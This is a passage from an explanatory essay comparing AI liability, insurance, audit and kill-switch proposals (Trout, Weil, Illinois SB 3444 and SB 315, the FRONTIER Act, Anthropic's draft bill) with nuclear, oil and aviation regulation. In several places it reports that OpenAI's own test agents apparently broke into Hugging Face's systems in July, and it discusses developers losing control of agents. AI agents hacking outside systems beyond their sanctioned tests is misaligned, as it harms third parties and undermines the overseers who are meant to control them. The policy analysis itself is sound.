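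The outcome in the last row is also more likely for AI. People go on buying electricity after a reactor accident, and utilities can often pass costs on to them. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and raise money from many of the same investors, so a disaster that ruined one could badly hurt the others. On paper, the largest could afford the pledge. In May 2026 Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion, and the $20 billion pledge is about 2% of that. If its value fell by 90%, as TEPCO's did, the pledge would be 22% of its value, and it might have to raise the money by selling shares when few people wanted them. Lawmakers could avoid this by making developers deposit the money or buy guarantees in advance, as tanker owners must, but that would tie up a lot of capital.

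AI developers also probably would not police each other as reactor operators do through INPO. Utilities did not compete for customers, while AI developers compete for almost everything and have reason to hide an unreleased model from their rivals. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law, which would allow them to cooperate but would not give them a reason to. INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the NRC. A formula that sets what developers owe by their computing power and revenue mostly measures size, so a small careless developer would owe less than a large careful one.

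### The government as insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure losses that no private insurer would cover. Developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a federal insurance scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in regular surveys how likely they were.

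Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would pay the experts by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and answers that turn out more common than predicted earn a bonus. For example, if the experts on average expect 10% of the group to say that the risk is above one in 100, but 30% say so, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, because people who hold a view tend to predict that it will be more common than other people predict, so a sincere answer is more likely than an insincere one to beat the group's prediction. Most of the experts would have to be independent, and Trout would also exclude a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

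The fees would pay for safety research, with public money added by a formula that favors projects with broad support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, public money would bring its total to $16 million, while a project that got $4 million from a single developer would get no public money.

The federal government charged this kind of fee when it indemnified nuclear reactors, multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout points out that this gave owners no reason to run their plants more carefully. But his recommendation to base the AI fee on computing power is open to the same criticism unless the survey also distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. The truth serum can only collect honest opinions, and the fee depends heavily on them. If the government stands behind $180 billion and the chance of a total loss is one in 10,000, the fee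 for a training run should be $18 million. If the chance is one in 100, it should be $1.8 billion. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax on deepwater wells had the same problem. Trout says his mechanisms need more testing.

Some losses would exceed any pool. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and says an AI system might help somebody release something worse. The five-developer pool could pay 80% of the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina, but only 0.6% of the cost of the pandemic. A disaster that killed most people would leave nobody to pay or to sue, and Trout writes that governments are "also judgment-proof" in that case. A fee paid before training, or a rule that stops the training run, would still have some effect on a developer because, unlike a payment due afterwards, neither depends on anyone surviving to make a claim.

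### Punishing the near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes punitive damages to deal with losses too large for a developer to pay. According to Trout, a critic of the idea, courts would award them when a harm the developer can pay for is a sign of a much larger one it couldn't pay for.

Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and the court finds that the same flaw had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A developer worth $10 billion could not have paid the other $90 billion. The court would therefore add 1/1000 × $90 billion, or $90 million, to the $10 million the developer owes the hospital. This would penalize the developer for the risk while it is still solvent, which ordinary damages for a catastrophe would not do.

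Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also thinks juries would be guessing at the probabilities, and that a developer might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety. The Supreme Court's ruling in the Exxon Valdez case, which limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation, supports him. The limit covered only maritime cases, but applying it to the example would cut the $90 million to $10 million, the amount of the hospital's compensation.

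Weil's proposal also doesn't cover near misses that hurt nobody, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, because nobody would have grounds to sue. And it makes admitting a near miss more expensive, whereas aviation got pilots to report near misses by promising them some protection. A developer facing $90 million in punitive damages would have a strong reason to describe the hospital's problem as an ordinary software fault.

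### The Illinois shield

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have reduced AI developers' liability. The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a report on the model and a safety protocol that it could write itself, and had followed the protocol before release.

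SB 3444's liability shield would have applied only to the largest losses. A merely careless developer could have owed $900 million for a hacking spree that did $900 million of damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act also protects careless firms, but in return it gives victims an insured fund. SB 3444 would have given them no fund, only a document published on a website. The Oil Pollution Act seems a better model, since it ties a tanker owner's liability cap to safety rules that someone else wrote.

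OpenAI supported the bill at first. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the company favoured the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill and said a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*.

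In May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. She said it had backed the bill because it wanted consistent rules across the country, and that some people had taken its silence about the shield as an endorsement. This is hard to accept at face value, since the shield was the main thing the bill offered and, as Transformer notes, the bill's sponsor had called it an OpenAI initiative. But OpenAI did change its position, and both it and Anthropic endorsed the rival bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits.

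SB 3444 missed its deadline, went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*), and had not moved again by mid-June. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It gives victims no new right to sue (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million. Schweikert also reports that lawmakers moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028, so the audits may begin a year later than other accounts say.

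### Suing over rogue agents

Some members of Congress want AI developers and operators to face more liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. The AI Agent Accountability Act comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and the CLAIM Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

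Damages should work well against hacking on the scale seen so far. OpenAI could pay the costs of the Hugging Face break-in many times over, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise. If such cases became common, insurers would get the claims record that nuclear insurers never had, and they could charge careless developers more. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents were probably responsible. A developer that expects a lawsuit has less reason to come forward, so these bills would work better alongside a strict reporting duty like the one for oil spills.

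### Who could stop a model

The bills most likely to become the main federal law rely on audits and a power to stop dangerous models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in June 2026. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model by emergency order if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

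Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft based on a framework the company published in June. The bill would apply only to companies with very large models and either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review these companies and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

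| Proposal | Outside check | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
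| AI Kill Switch Act | – | Homeland Security Secretary | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government tests | Energy Department | Developer doesn't comply with the testing programme |

The last of these, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is the closest to a licence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, and could not release the model unless they complied. The bill would require developers to have their models tested, but it seems to set no score that a model must reach. The NRC, by contrast, can refuse to license a reactor it considers unsafe.

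The FRONTIER Act's emergency power improves on the laws now in force by covering development and internal use as well as release. It could therefore have applied to the model behind the July break-in, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the government act only when disaster is close, which could miss dangers like those in the older industries. Such a rule suits a model that is already out of control better than a badly run developer. The NRC shut Peach Bottom when no accident was imminent. After the first 737 MAX crash, a judge looking at the FAA's figures might well have decided that a second crash was not an imminent risk.

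There is a case for setting a high bar and involving a judge, because a complete halt would cost a company with $40 billion of annual revenue about $110 million a day, and an official could order one for bad reasons. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government used export controls to force the suspension, and Zimmermann's newspaper reported that it lifted them after the company added safeguards. So Washington can already stop a model without any AI law, at least for a while. Anthropic's draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from doing so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER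 Act.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but Boeing's representatives were on a salary too, and many still reported undue pressure. An evaluator that wants next year's contract is in a similar position. Government licensing of auditors might help, since an auditor could then lose its license for being lenient. Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in a June discussion draft, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the most serious AI safety bill so far. Their auditors would also have judged whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, while auditors in Illinois only check that the developer follows its own plan.

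Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has published a framework that addresses the gap in California's reporting rules. Developers would have to report promptly if they lost control of agents or if a critical safeguard failed. As Crowell & Moring describes it, the duty applies even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the July break-in and perhaps the warnings in May and June.

### Prospects in the next Congress

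Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses, and Crowell & Moring expect them to press for AI safety rules. In one exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

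Any law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down, and the accord he signed with the developers in September is voluntary. That makes some proposals very unlikely to pass before 2029, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. A law requiring audits and incident reports has a better chance, because the largest developers want one. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

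The hardest question may be whether a federal law should override state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and the June discussion draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Many Democrats object, and Republican leaders may not accept a bill that leaves state laws in place. The same dispute held up a federal oil-spill law until the Exxon Valdez spill, after which Congress settled it in the states' favour.

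### Can anyone measure the risk?

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk by listing the ways each pump, valve and operator could fail and combining the probabilities. Nobody can do this for an AI model, because its behaviour comes from an enormous number of values that training adjusts automatically, and no engineer can say what each one is for. Critics of the nuclear analogy can fairly say that a licence is meaningless if the regulator cannot calculate the risk.

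But the United States required licences and insurance for reactors when the AEC could only poll experts about the odds of a disaster, and it began licensing pilots without a risk model. Setting premiums and fees requires an estimate of the probability of an accident, but writing rules about reporting, investigation and when to stop does not. The objection is therefore much stronger against Trout's schemes than against Cantwell's.

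Reactors of a given design run for decades, so inspectors can learn from each of them, while AI developers replace their models within months. The tests that auditors would use are also immature. Anthropic calls frontier AI evaluation a "young" discipline in the framework behind its bill (Anthropic, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar plan from OpenAI for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. TechNet, an industry group, told Illinois senators that without national standards auditors would be making highly subjective judgements. The sponsor replied that specialist firms and the big accounting companies could do the work. They could probably check compliance, but it is less clear that they could judge danger.

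### Models that a licence can't reach

A reactor stays where it is built, but anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets people download its models, and Transformer cites a test that put one of them three to six months behind the leading Western systems. If that gap is typical, a dangerous ability that American licensing kept off the market would be available elsewhere in less than a year.

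Oil shipping had a version of this problem. The United States could impose double hulls on foreign tankers because their owners wanted to use its ports, and the shadow fleet escapes insurance checks by avoiding countries that make them. People can run a downloaded model without passing through any similar checkpoint. Running thousands of agents at once does take large data centres, though, and governments can find and regulate those. A licence would also still apply to the handful of companies with the most capable models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests have produced the most serious incidents so far. The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on licences to keep abilities from spreading, but it does little to weaken the case for using them to make the leading developers run safer tests.

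### Who a licence would keep out

Large firms sometimes favor regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more. In August 2026, after OpenAI pointed to its support for California's law, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the company might also be protecting its lead. The airlines supported the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 for much the same reason. A company with this motive can still be right about the danger, but the motive gives lawmakers good reason to be suspicious of thresholds and exemptions that the developers wrote themselves.

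The best measurement of which companies get pushed out comes from Texas, where compulsory bonds drove out many of the smallest drillers but barely reduced total output. The AI proposals mostly spare small companies, since they apply only to companies with at least hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or research spending. Compulsory cover of $20 billion, however, could leave only three or four developers in the market. Trout answers that the AI industry will tend towards a few giant companies anyway.

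Delay may do more harm than concentration. An AI model that waited 18 months, the NRC's new deadline for deciding on a reactor, would be several generations out of date, and people would go without any benefits it offered in the meantime. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called even the voluntary federal testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 a mistake, because he sees it as the groundwork for licensing. Lawmakers could avoid much of the delay by licensing the developer instead of each model. Airlines are regulated this way: they hold operating certificates, and inspectors visit them continually without approving every flight. Such a licence would have covered OpenAI's testing arrangements in July, when no product was awaiting approval.

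### Is AI an ordinary technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it. Most of the risk then arises where people use AI. Hospitals, banks and airlines already have regulators who know the work and can set rules for AI as they do for any other equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding failures than restrict who can build the technology.

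Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much stricter rules for AI, but he compares it to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are ordinary technologies with strict regulators. So the dispute is partly about whether AI needs its own regulator. The FAA was responsible for catching flaws in MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, and a separate software regulator would have known less about how pilots react.

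The July break-in is a problem for this view because it happened during a developer's own tests, before anyone had put the model to use in any sector, so no bank or hospital regulator had a reason to be watching. Defenders of the view can reply that ordinary security staff contained the damage, that existing law gave California grounds to sue, and that the harm was small. As Baker Botts points out, none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.
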